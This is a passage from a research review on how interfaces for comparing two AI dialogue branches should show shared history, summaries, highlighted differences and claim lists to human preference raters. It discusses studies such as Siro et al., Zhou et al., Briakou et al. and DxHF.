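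One study used five independent attempts at each of 300 coding issues. On 51 issues, some attempts succeeded and others failed. For each of these, software picked the successful and the failed attempt that were most alike, based on their sequences of actions and the files they explored and changed. The failed attempt had ended naturally in 43 of the 51 pairs and had timed out or crashed in the other eight.

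In the first stage, the model GLM-5.1 received both complete traces and was told which had succeeded. It was instructed to ignore "harmless ordering differences, equivalent reads, and wording changes". A difference counted if it changed something substantial, such as the agent's theory of the bug, the content of an edit, how it tested its work or its decision to stop. The model returned a step number for each trace, because the same decision can come at step 12 in one and step 17 in the other.

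In the second stage, the model received only what had happened before the chosen point in each trace, plus the next action without its result. It then judged whether the two situations were comparable and whether both actions were reasonable. It did this twice, with the order of the traces swapped the second time.

GLM-5.1 located a difference in 44 of the 51 pairs. Among the 43 pairs that ended naturally, it found a difference in 40 and rated both actions reasonable or possibly reasonable in 31. Most of the differences concerned how the agent wrote or tested the fix. In six of the 43 pairs, the second-stage verdict depended on the order of the traces.

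Li and colleagues repeated the audit with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which located a difference in 41 of the 43 pairs. The two models agreed fairly well on where the difference was. Including the timed-out pairs, both found a difference in 43 cases, and in 20 of them they chose exactly the same step in both traces. They agreed much less on whether both actions were reasonable. They gave the same answer for 60.5% of pairs, but about 55% agreement was expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.129.

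Neither audit establishes that the chosen difference caused the failure. Both models had the outcome in the first stage, and a reader who knows the outcome can usually find a turning point. The audits also used the most similar pairs of traces available, which makes a difference easier to locate. Raters comparing ordinary chats rarely have anything like a test result that they could give the model to show which conversation succeeded.

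Shen and colleagues tested directly whether such turning points are real, using single failed runs rather than pairs. They restarted the agent many times from successive points in its trace and counted how often it solved the task. If the success rate falls sharply between step 5 and step 6, step 6 caused the drop. In one run, the decisive step was an ordinary file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before the search and in none of 32 from after it.

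The researchers restarted 47 failed runs an average of 331 times each and asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each trace. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in success rate. The success rate did not fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested directly. A human annotator with a background in software engineering did little better, with 2 of 23 marks in the right place. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

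The target partly explains these results. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss, because the agent's chances declined over many steps. In simulations, even the full set of restarts identified the exact step only 28% of the time. The four models might also have done better if they had seen a successful run alongside the failed one, as Li and colleagues' models did. Still, when two models agree on a turning point, these results give a reason to doubt that it is the right one.

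### Where the branches should start

Software can find the first difference between two transcripts without any judgement beyond the choice of normalisation rules. The first consequential difference is the earliest one that changes which transcript is better or whether the task succeeds. To find it, someone has to judge the content or run an experiment like Shen and colleagues'.

These two points often coincide when one saved chat produced both transcripts. In the cooking example, both are at message 9. Earlier differences in wording separate them. If the assistant asks "How many guests are you expecting?" in message 3 of one transcript and "How many people are coming?" in the other, the first difference moves to message 3. An interface that shows the shared prefix once and then both branches would then show 2,200 words instead of 1,600.

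Starting the branches at message 9 and treating messages 3 to 8 as equivalent can hide a difference that matters later. For example, the assistant in transcript A might also promise, while discussing the oven, to keep every dish free of nuts. A model asked to find the difference that mattered would reasonably choose message 9, where the almond torte appears. A rater who started there would miss the promise and so wouldn't know that the assistant broke it.

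The branches should start at the first difference that remains after cautious normalisation. If a model is used to predict which difference is consequential, the interface can mark that difference inside the branches and leave the surrounding text visible. A wrong mark may still mislead the rater, but the rater can see the text needed to notice the error.

With independent runs, this rule saves almost no reading, because the first difference comes near the beginning. Alignment can still place corresponding steps side by side, and a mark can suggest where to look first. Gupta and colleagues' data show why the rest should stay open. Among the pairs whose answers differed, the most common first difference was the number of searches the assistant ran at the start, in 20.1% of cases. In another 185 pairs, the searches were effectively the same, and the only difference that mattered was in the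 last message, where the answers contradicted each other on a matter of fact. For example, one answer said that users could not reset a certain kind of test environment, and the other said they could, with caution.

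## Replacing the earlier turns with an excerpt or a summary

An interface can leave out the turns before the divergence point, keep the last few messages, quote the user's first request, or show a model-written summary. In the cooking chat, keeping the three messages before the dessert would lose the nut allergy, and it would take seven to reach back to message 2.

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tried all of these options on the same set of replies in *Context Does Matter*. Their raters judged single replies rather than preference pairs, but no other experiment covered here varies the earlier turns as directly.

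### Six ways of showing the same replies

The replies came from 40 conversations in ReDial, a set of more than 11,000 dialogues in which one person looks for a film and another recommends one. Raters judged the human recommender as if it were an automatic system. A typical dialogue had 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each, so a whole conversation was shorter than many single replies from current chatbots.

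Seventy-eight crowd workers took part, and three judged each reply in each display. They rated relevance and usefulness in separate tasks. For relevance, they decided whether the recommended film fitted the user's request. For usefulness, they also saw the user's next message and chose between "very", "somewhat" and "not useful". A film can fit the request but not be useful to someone who dislikes its main actor.

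Three of the displays showed the current exchange alone, with three earlier messages, or with seven, which Siro and colleagues treat as the full history. The other three showed the current exchange with a substitute for the history. One substitute was the user's first stated request, which a simple rule found by searching the first three user messages for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". GPT-4 wrote the other two: a summary about half as long as the dialogue, and a short statement of the user's goal that began "the user wants".

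The table gives Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| What the rater saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Full history | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first stated request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 statement of the user's need | 0.51 | 0.53 |

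Raters agreed more about relevance as they saw more of the conversation. They agreed most about usefulness when they saw part of the history, and less when they saw all of it. Siro and colleagues attribute this to conflicting evidence. Sometimes the recommender suggested a film that the user had already mentioned or seen, and the user then said they would watch it. Raters with the full history had to weigh the repetition against the user's friendly answer, and they reached different judgments. Raters with a shorter history may have agreed more because they couldn't see the repetition.

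These kappas are imprecise. For two raters and 40 items, with chance agreement at one half, a kappa of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13. Averaging over three raters reduces the error somewhat, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance, and even the rise from 0.53 to 0.70 is only suggestive. Siro and colleagues tested whether each kappa differed from zero, which is much easier to show than a difference between two displays.

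### Labels that change with the display

Siro and colleagues took a majority vote for each reply and checked how often two displays led to the same label.

| Displays compared | Same relevance label | Same usefulness label |
|---|---|---|
| No history and three messages | 58.54% | 41.71% |
| Three messages and full history | 68.29% | 28.3% |
| No history and full history | 60.98% | 14.63% |

The 14.63% is six matches in 41, but the paper describes 40 dialogues, so there may be a small counting error. Even so, the rate is well below the one-third or so expected from choosing at random among three labels. Noise alone would rarely push it that low, so the history probably moved the labels in a consistent direction.

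Raters who had not seen the earlier messages judged more replies relevant and more replies useful than raters who had. Siro and colleagues suggest that the raters without history made favourable assumptions because they had no evidence against the system. This happened especially when the user referred back to something, for example by asking for a film like the one they had requested earlier.

The match rate also limits how accurate the labels can have been. Suppose every reply has one correct label. Where two displays lead to different labels, at most one of them is right. If a and b are the accuracies of the two displays and m is the share of matching labels, then

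a + b ≤ 1 + m.

With m = 0.1463, the less accurate of the two displays produced the correct usefulness label at most 57% of the time. Yet raters using the same display agreed reasonably well, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.56. A developer who tried only one of these displays and measured only agreement would not have noticed the low accuracy.

Some of the label changes may have been no bigger than a move from "very" to "somewhat" useful, which counts as a mismatch. Siro and colleagues also didn't give the same display to a second group of workers, so we don't know how often the labels would have changed anyway. They had no ratings from the original users either, so they decline to name a best display.

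If missing history makes both replies in a preference pair look better, the rater may still choose the right one, but only if the history counts equally against both. In the cooking chat it does not, because hiding message 2 removes the one serious objection to the torte and does not make the sponge look any better.

### A quoted request against a model's summary

Showing raters the user's first stated request produced the highest kappa on both questions and required no language model. ReDial suits this method unusually well because its users tend to keep one preference throughout the conversation. Siro and colleagues recommend simple rules for data like this and language models for conversations in which the topic or the user's preferences shift, but they did not run the experiment on such conversations.

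The method would work for the cooking chat partly by luck. The user mentions the allergy in the same message as her request for help, so quoting the whole message would preserve it. If she had mentioned it in message 8, while discussing the budget, the quotation would have left it out. A rater reading the user's own words might not suspect that anything was missing.

Agreement among raters who saw the request also doesn't show that they were right. They called 60% of the replies not useful, while raters who saw the GPT-4 summary called 45% of the same replies not useful. The usefulness labels from the summary display matched those from the other displays more consistently. Siro and colleagues conclude that raters who saw the request often agreed on a label, but that it may not always have been the most accurate one.

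GPT-4's statement of the user's need did not measurably improve agreement. Kappas were slightly lower than with no history, but the differences are within the noise. Siro and colleagues report that the model sometimes misrepresented the order of events and how users expressed themselves.

The researchers used software to compare the film titles in each summary with those in the dialogue, and replaced 15 summaries that contained fewer than two-thirds of the titles. They then read a random 30% of the generated texts themselves. A summary could still pass the title check with a third of the films missing, and counting titles would not catch the loss of a condition such as "nothing too violent".

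Raters complained that the summaries did not convey the user's emotion, and that this limited their judgments. In one of GPT-4's sample summaries, the system suggested *The Snowman* "but the user declined", and the reader can't tell whether the user was amused, bored or annoyed. The user's mood matters little for a film recommendation, but in a conversation about a bereavement it may decide which of two replies is better.

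Another sample summary ends with the user showing interest in the recommended film. If the recommendation was the reply being judged, the summary showed relevance raters the user's reaction, which the design otherwise withheld. A summary for a preference pair needs to stop where the two dialogues diverge, or it will describe one of the branches the rater is supposed to compare.

The workers in this experiment had little to read. Seven messages of 14 words take about 25 seconds at 240 words a minute. The workers earned $0.40 per task and an average of $14 an hour, which implies about 103 seconds per task. Siro and colleagues report that the substitutes took less time than the full history, but removing the history altogether could save only about a quarter of the time per task. With transcripts of 40 long turns, the substitutes would save far more time, but a summary would also have to leave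 out far more.

### What newer summarisers leave out

Later models write fuller summaries than GPT-4. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, telling them only to summarise the conversation above. They listed the key facts in each conversation. Another model then checked how many of these facts each summary contained (completeness) and what share of the summary's claims the conversation supported (faithfulness).

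The table compares GPT-4o, a successor to the model that Siro and colleagues used, with GPT-5, which wrote the most complete summaries in the study. The table leaves out two of the six kinds of conversation, interviews and screenplays.

| Kind of conversation | Average length (tokens) | Completeness, GPT-4o | Completeness, GPT-5 | Faithfulness, GPT-4o | Faithfulness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
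| Everyday chat | 215 | 74.1% | 81.8% | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| Customer service | 266 | 80.2% | 91.1% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 73.7% | 91.2% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 36.5% | 80.7% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| All six kinds | 4,394 | 59.6% | 81.7% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

GPT-5's advantage is largest for long conversations, where a rater would most want a summary. But its summaries left out about one key fact from each customer-service chat and two from each healthcare consultation, estimated from the average number of key facts in each.

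Faithfulness barely changed between the two models. Summaries in the study contained about 22 separate claims on average, so GPT-5's rate of 3.6% unsupported claims would mean nearly one per summary. Models that reason at length before answering wrote more complete summaries than similar models that do not, but sometimes less faithful ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B included 68.9% of key facts, against 59.8% for the ordinary version, but its faithfulness was lower, at 93.9% against 95.3%.

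The faithfulness scores are somewhat doubtful because a model did the checking. Its balanced accuracy against human judgments (the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims) was 0.871. With that many errors, it can't measure a 3.6% error rate very precisely, and some of the apparent inventions may be its own mistakes.

The list of key facts also shows how hard it is to decide what a summary should include. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the facts, then reviewed its own list and rejected 4,759 as inessential. Human experts checked the rejected facts and unanimously restored 1,659 (35%), almost one per conversation. The experts agreed only moderately about which facts were key, with a kappa of 0.60.

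Preference pairs add a difficulty that none of these tests covers, because whether a fact in the shared opening matters depends on what happens in the branches. The nut allergy decides the cooking comparison because one dessert contains almonds. If both desserts had been nut-free, the oven's size might have mattered more. A model that summarises only the opening has to guess which facts to keep. If it also received both branches, it could pick out the relevant facts, but it would then be making part of the comparison for the rater, and a mistake would favour one side.

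When a summary leaves out a fact, all the raters who read it lack that fact, so a majority vote can't correct for the omission. Generating a separate summary for each rater may not help much, because a single model tends to leave out the same fact each time. Summaries from several models might work better.

### Summaries in front of working reviewers

Asylum caseworkers in the UK have used model-written summaries to make decisions with far higher stakes than a preference label. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week pilots in 2024, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and a comparison group logged 95 without it. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies that a review took about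 72 minutes without the tool.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker received it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or lacked information. A later review of a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. This is mildly reassuring, but caseworkers saw only summaries that had passed the check. Preference raters compare so many pairs that checking every summary would use up much of the time saved.

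The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved. A summary of folded chat turns would have the same problem if it had no links. A rater who reads "the user wants a birthday dinner and has a dietary restriction" would have to search the whole opening to find the details in message 2.

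Only 26 people answered the survey after the first pilot. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it.

Alsherif and Deen (2026) argue for suspending the tool in their briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*. They write that it uses GPT-4o and that the Home Office completed its rollout in April 2026, and they object that caseworkers don't have to check the summaries against the original transcripts. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, and the briefing presents one side of the dispute. The Home Office maintains that caseworkers cannot use the tool by itself to make a decision. Both statements can be true, since a caseworker may have the full transcript and still rely on the summary for a detail without checking it.

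In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's summaries included only 36.5% of the key facts from long meetings. However, those tests used a one-line instruction, while the Home Office uses its own, which it has declined to disclose. A more specific instruction could produce considerably better summaries.

None of the caseworkers the Home Office interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people may be poor judges of this. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI summaries influenced 278 people who were considering products on Amazon. Participants read a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and finally whichever they had not yet seen. After each step they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers reversed the opinions in real summaries to create positive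 and negative versions, so some summaries contradicted the reviews.

The summaries changed opinions more when participants read them before the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence whether participants read them first or second, and only the reviews could displace a first impression. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their ratings more.

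The task in Wang and colleagues' experiment, buying a dog leash for a friend, is very different from comparing two dialogues, but their findings on reading order are relevant. A summary that replaces the earlier turns usually comes first on the screen, where they found it had the most influence. Their experiment required participants to read the reviews afterwards, but a rater may never open a collapsed history. They also cite earlier research which found that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. An interface could ask raters to open the original turns for a random share of pairs, and the developer could then count how often their choices change.

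### The memory summaries at OpenAI

A September 2026 article in 404 Media, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and to rate and criticise the replies. The material they read can include whole conversations.

According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which relayed more of the article's details, a reviewer summarizes what the user was trying to accomplish, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. In Siro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 stated the user's need and the rater read it. Having reviewers write the summary means they must read at least enough of the conversation to do so, but it takes time, and different reviewers may describe the same need differently.

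The reviewers also see a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's past use of ChatGPT that can include personal context and sometimes location. International Business Times Australia reports that one accompanies each conversation. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes it more loosely, as part of the version of the chat reviewers receive.

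The memory summary covers earlier chats rather than earlier turns of the current one, so it can add evidence that the transcript lacks. If the user in the cooking example had mentioned her child's allergy a month before but not in this chat, the summary might be a reviewer's only way to learn of it. The summary could also mislead reviewers, because an outdated entry could make a good reply look careless and a missing entry could hide a reply's mistake.

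How much this matters depends on what the reviewers judge. Tom's Hardware reports that they assess whether a reply answers the question and whether it is patronising, sycophantic or full of emojis, and flag only obvious factual mistakes. A reviewer can often spot too many emojis without any history, but recognising sycophancy may require knowing what the user said earlier, and perhaps what the assistant said before the user objected.

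## Marking the words or claims that differ

An interface can keep both texts on the screen and mark where they differ, so that the rater spends less effort finding the differences and more judging them. Excerpts and summaries instead save reading by leaving text out.

### Comparing word by word

The most familiar tool of this kind shows what an editor changed between two drafts of a document. It finds the longest common subsequence of words and divides the drafts into blocks. Software can match the turns of two branches in a similar way. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) names four types of block: equal, insert, replace and delete. The tool colours every block except the equal ones.

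Marking the words that differ works well when one text is an edited copy of the other. For example, if an editor changes 25 to 35 in the recipe step "Bake the sponge for 25 minutes, then cool it in the tin", the tool marks only that number, the one word out of 12 that matters for the comparison.

A different assistant, writing the step from scratch, might say, "Give it 25 minutes in the oven, and don't turn it out until it has cooled." The advice is the same, but the longest common subsequence is only "25 minutes in the", so the tool marks 20 of the 28 words in the two sentences, or 71%. The match on "in the" is a coincidence, because the phrase is about the tin in one sentence and the oven in the other.

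Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) write in *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on text revision, that word matching often misses paraphrases and moved passages. It also tends to treat edits with different meanings as the same kind of change. Newer methods match stretches of text by meaning instead.

A rewrite can change most of the wording while keeping most of the meaning. When language models rewrote human-written texts in *ARB* (2026), the normalised edit distance (roughly the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, as a share of text length) was 0.602, and the similarity in meaning was 0.886 out of 1. When a model rewrote its own earlier output, the edit distance was 0.348.

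Two independent replies to the same request probably differ more than a text and its rewrite, because the rewriter works from the original. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, collected 50 answers to each of about 5,000 prompts from each of 12 models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the least alike of any pair of models when compared by words, but similar when compared by meaning. These models are old, but the repeated answers that Gupta and colleagues collected showed the same pattern. In a branched dialogue, the replies at the divergence point are usually separate samples, so a word-by-word comparison colours almost all of the text where the rater needs help.

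Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, tried several kinds of marking with 24 graduate students. In the harder of two tasks, a student had up to ten minutes to list the differences between 25 replies from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. One kind of marking coloured each reply's five most distinctive words, those frequent in that reply and rare in the others. The students liked it least and preferred a view that gave the same colour to sentences with similar wording and similar positions in the replies.

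Students found more differences with these tools than with a plain list of replies, but took longer (9.7 minutes against 8.8). In the easier task, choosing and editing one of nine rewritten emails, the tools made no significant difference to success or time. One student reported not finishing a sentence if its colour matched that of a sentence already read. This saves time, but a reader could miss a difference that way, because "fold in the ground almonds" and "fold in the ground oats" would probably get the same colour.

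### Highlighting phrase pairs in translations

Two sentences in different languages have few words in common, so people comparing translations need a different kind of marking. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) introduces a method that marks pairs of phrases, one in each text, that account for a difference in meaning. The experiments used a multilingual version of BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, and a current model would probably choose better highlights.

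The method begins with a scoring model, R, that scores a sentence pair higher the closer the two sentences are in meaning. Other software then links corresponding words across the two languages and uses these links to build a list of phrase pairs. Each phrase is an unbroken run of words, and every link that starts inside one phrase must end inside the other. Phrases on either side can include words without a link.

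The list therefore includes imperfect matches as well as exact ones. In one example, an English text calls a song a "national anthem", while the French text calls it a *chant patriotique* (patriotic song). The English text also includes "for many years", which has no counterpart in the French text.

To choose what to highlight, the software deletes each phrase pair in turn and scores what is left. If the score rises by more than a set margin, the deleted phrases were probably part of the difference. Among these candidates, it picks the phrase pair p with the highest value of

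R(S without p) × e^(−|p| / |S|),

where |p| is the number of words in the phrase pair and |S| is the number in both sentences together. The second factor favours short highlights. If the remaining score is negative, the minus sign in the exponent becomes a plus, because otherwise the factor would favour long ones.

For example, two sentences might have 40 words between them. Deleting a 20-word phrase pair raises the score to 1.3, and deleting a 4-word pair raises it to 1.0. The long pair gets 1.3 × e^(−0.5) = 0.79 and the short pair gets 1.0 × e^(−0.1) = 0.90, so the software highlights the short one. It then removes that pair and searches again until no deletion helps or the score indicates the remaining texts are equivalent.

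Without the length factor, the software highlighted more than half of each sentence pair, while human annotators marked about 40%. Briakou and colleagues also compared the method with LIME and SHAP, two standard techniques which mark single words that influenced a model's output. On the English sentences, the overlap with human highlights, measured by F1 score, was 62 out of 100 for the phrase pairs, 41 for both LIME and SHAP, and 43 for words marked at random. Highlights from a well-known method are therefore not necessarily meaningful.

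### People who compared translations with highlights

Briakou and colleagues ran two studies with bilingual crowdworkers, and in both, some participants saw highlights and others did not. Those who saw them were told only that the highlights were "AI-generated and indicative of meaning differences".

In one study, participants judged whether a translation differed in meaning from the original and, if so, whether the difference was an addition or a change. The sentences were English–French and English–Spanish, with 12 participants for each language pair. Each condition had 50 sentence pairs, and the researchers had used ChatGPT to introduce a small difference into 15 of them. In one sentence, "the title of executive producer" became "a senior role". Another ten pairs had the same meaning but a rearranged structure, to make them harder to recognise as equivalent. Three people judged each pair.

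Participants with highlights had higher precision (the share of reported differences that were real) and higher recall (the share of real differences that they reported). This held for both language pairs and after a majority vote. Agreement was also higher, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 with highlights and 0.51 without for English–French, and 0.52 with and 0.33 without for English–Spanish.

The evidence is thin, however. Only six people worked in each condition for each language pair, and the researchers tested the gains in accuracy at the 10% significance level, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.

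The other study was about serious errors in English translations of Portuguese. Of its 50 translations, 30 had no serious error. Ten had errors from an existing benchmark, such as invented or untranslated passages. The last ten had one or two words changed, which reversed the meaning, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". Five people judged each translation with highlights and five without. The paper reports 40 participants, although this design needs only 20 with each person judging 25 translations.

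The highlights improved recall, mainly of reversed meanings, which participants without highlights often missed completely. Those participants usually noticed the benchmark errors but sometimes rated them as minor, and highlights made no significant difference for these errors. Precision did not improve significantly for any type of error.

This pattern is encouraging for preference annotation. Highlights helped most with small, local changes that hurried readers overlook. The almonds in an appealing torte recipe are that kind of detail.

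The choice of material probably favoured the highlights, though. In both studies, the researchers took the error-free sentences from those that the scoring model already rated as equivalent. The software stops when it reaches that rating, so it would have marked little in these sentences, and the presence of a highlight was enough to suggest an error. In ordinary use, the model would also misjudge some good translations and mark them. Even in the Portuguese study, some participants complained of many false positives, and some worried that they would miss errors in text without highlights.

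Briakou and colleagues don't report separate times for the two conditions, so we don't know whether highlights saved time. The first study took 20 minutes on average, or 48 seconds per sentence pair, including the tutorial and the final survey.

### Splitting replies into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, UIST 2025) applied a similar idea to preference annotation. Its interface is for choosing the more helpful of two replies, and it compares claims rather than words or phrases. The researchers drew on a finding from the 1970s that people often make better judgments when they break a question into parts.

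The software first divides each reply into sentences, and GPT-4o then splits each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. GPT-4o is instructed to use the original words, but it sometimes adds or changes a few. The sentence "Melt the chocolate, fold in the ground almonds and bake for 35 minutes" would become three claims, with the almonds on a separate line. This separation could be the interface's most useful feature for the rater in the cooking example.

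Another model then scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The interface prints less relevant claims in a lighter but still legible grey. Claims stay in their original order unless the rater clicks a button to sort them by relevance.

Finally, the software links similar claims across the two replies. It converts each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity. A line connects the linked claims, with a keyword from GPT-4o that sums up what they share. When the rater points at a claim, the interface highlights the claims linked to it in the other reply.

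Linked claims may still contradict each other. Cosine similarity could miss contradictions when it was computed from word counts, and *Contextualized Semantic Distance between Highly Overlapped Texts* (2021) shows that with embeddings it can also miss the change when "hot" replaces "cold" in an otherwise identical sentence. Embeddings have improved since then, but a link could still mislead a rater who reads only its keyword.

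Raters can ignore the claims, because the interface opens with the two full replies and shows the claims only after a rater clicks a "decompose" button. The full text then stays at the sides of the screen.

### Simulated raters

Shi and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters, using 50 pairs of replies from data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They used only conversations of one or two rounds. They left out replies with fewer than five sentences, pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, and questions they considered to need specialist knowledge, such as those about cooking recipes.

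Four simulated raters compared two replies using GPT-4o's helpfulness scores, given on a scale from 0 to 1. The first used the scores for the full replies, and the second added up the scores for each reply's claims. The third counted only claims with a relevance of at least 0.3, and the fourth also gave extra weight to linked claims. Each rater then chose a reply according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the scores multiplied by β. A higher β makes a rater follow the scores more consistently, and at β = 0 the rater chooses at random.

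The rater that used claims, relevance and links matched the original human choices most often at every level of β. Below β = 2, all three claim-based raters beat the one that used full replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that splitting replies into claims helps most when raters are unreliable.

There may be a simpler explanation. The paper describes the claim-based score as an average, but its formula is a sum. If the simulation used the formula, the claim-based raters had larger scores and so larger gaps between replies. Suppose GPT-4o gives two full replies 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better one 52% of the time. If each reply has ten claims with the same average scores, the totals are 8 and 7, and the rater picks the better one 73% of the time. The second rater looks much more reliable, although GPT-4o's average scores are the same in both cases.

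### What happened with 160 people

In the main experiment, Shi and colleagues tested the interface itself with 160 native English speakers, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Each participant made five choices with DxHF and five with the two replies simply shown side by side, and rated their certainty from 1 to 5 after each choice. Participants received £6 for half an hour's work.

In a smaller study, 36 other people made three choices with each of three versions: the full interface, one without links, and one without grey shading. The table shows how often participants chose the same reply as the original dataset. The number of choices is calculated from the number of participants.

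| Study | What raters saw | Choices | Same choice as the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 people | Two replies side by side | 800 | 61.6% |
| 160 people | DxHF | 800 | 66.3% |
| 36 people | DxHF | 108 | 66.7% |
| 36 people | DxHF without links | 108 | 65.7% |
| 36 people | DxHF without shading | 108 | 63% |

In the main study, DxHF raised the match rate by a statistically significant 4.7 percentage points (p = 0.03), or about 38 choices out of 800. Raters also took 18 seconds longer per choice on average. Shi and colleagues suggest that this was partly because raters were still learning the tool.

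The extra time makes it harder to say what caused the improvement. The claims may have helped directly, or they may have helped by keeping people reading longer. Gero and colleagues had the same difficulty, since students who spent more time also found more differences. Requiring the side-by-side group to spend another 18 seconds on each pair would help separate the two explanations.

The main study used only ten pairs of replies. The significance test allows for differences between people, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other pairs. DxHF raised the match rate by 4.7 points overall, but a 47-point gain on one pair and no change on the other nine would give the same average.

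The smaller study can't show which features matter. The full interface and the version without links differed by one choice, and removing the shading lowered the result by four choices. But participants rated the full version most useful, and the ratings of the three versions differed significantly.

### Accuracy and certainty in the DxHF study

Shi and colleagues call the match rate "accuracy", but it measures agreement with an earlier crowdworker's stored choice. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with such choices, and people aren't very consistent when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them.

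Errors in the stored choices could make the benefit of DxHF look smaller than it was. Suppose the stored choice is right with probability q, and a rater is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, they match with probability

m = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With q = 0.8, the match rates of 61.6% and 66.3% correspond to accuracies of 69% and 77%, a gain of about 8 points. But if both groups share a bias, for example towards confident-sounding replies, a higher match rate could mean only that raters share the bias more consistently. An expert's verdict on each of the ten pairs would have been more informative than another hundred participants.

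Shi and colleagues put particular emphasis on uncertain raters. Among the 138 participants who remained after they excluded those who gave the maximum certainty of 5, DxHF raised the match rate by 6.4 points (p = 0.006).

This fits their argument, but they do not report testing whether uncertain raters gained more than certain ones. If they excluded whole people rather than single answers, the remaining 22 must have done about 6 points worse with DxHF. With 110 choices per interface, that difference could easily be chance. Participants rated their certainty after using the interface, and several said DxHF had made them more confident, so the interface may have influenced who counted as uncertain.

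Participants tended to find DxHF useful for complicated questions and distracting for simple ones. One warned that a rater who reads only the claims may miss the overall impression of the text. Shi and colleagues agree and say the design is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style.

### From two replies to two branches

At the divergence point, a rater compares two replies to the same history, which is close to the task in the DxHF study. Claim lists could therefore work for message 9 of the cooking chat. For example, they would show that both desserts take 35 minutes but only one contains almonds.

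Linking claims is harder in later turns. If each reply has 15 claims, there are 225 possible links between two replies and 22,500 between two branches of ten replies each. Many of the similar claims will come from different points in the conversation. Matching the turns first and linking claims only within matched turns would avoid most of this clutter, although it would miss advice that one assistant gives early and the other gives late.

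A list of claims also omits who said what and when. Suppose an assistant says "bake for 55 minutes", the user asks whether that is right, and the assistant corrects it to 25. The list would contain two contradictory claims, but the rater needs to see that the second corrects the first. The list would also leave out questions, apologies and expressions of sympathy because they are not claims, even though they can determine which branch is better.

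The biggest gap is that both systems mark only differences between the two texts, so neither would mark the nut allergy in message 2, which is part of the shared opening. DxHF would list the almonds as a claim without a counterpart, along with the chocolate, the serving tip and everything else that only the torte recipe mentions. A rater who had forgotten the allergy would have no reason to pick out the almonds.

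The relevance score may not reveal that a claim violates a condition of the request, even though the model that calculates the score receives the conversation as well as the claim. Such a claim can be highly relevant to the request, or it can look unimportant. For example, "Decorate with marzipan leaves" sounds like an optional extra, so the model could give it a low score and the interface would fade it, although marzipan contains almonds.

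Neither experiment tested whether raters connect what they read in a branch to something said several turns earlier. Briakou and colleagues used pairs of short texts, and Shi and colleagues used conversations of at most two rounds.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs of messages and other actions by AI agents. Raters marked whether each action leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task required. They saw a short description of the situation and the user's instruction, but not the agent's memories or the long record of its tool results. Tamber and colleagues report that raters judged omissions largely by what the other response included, so they had little chance of noticing a fact that both responses left out.

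Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low figure mostly to how rarely raters marked omissions, which they did in 16.5% of responses. Two people who each marked that share at random would agree 72% of the time, and the raters agreed 75.8% of the time.

Their interface also has a feature that would suit branches. Raters first submit their labels, their preference and a written explanation. They then see a model's list of the information in each response, which marks what appears in only one, and can revise their answers. The list contains no judgments about privacy or relevance. Tamber and colleagues chose this order so that the list could correct oversights without influencing the first judgment. The list can't save reading time, because raters have already read both responses.

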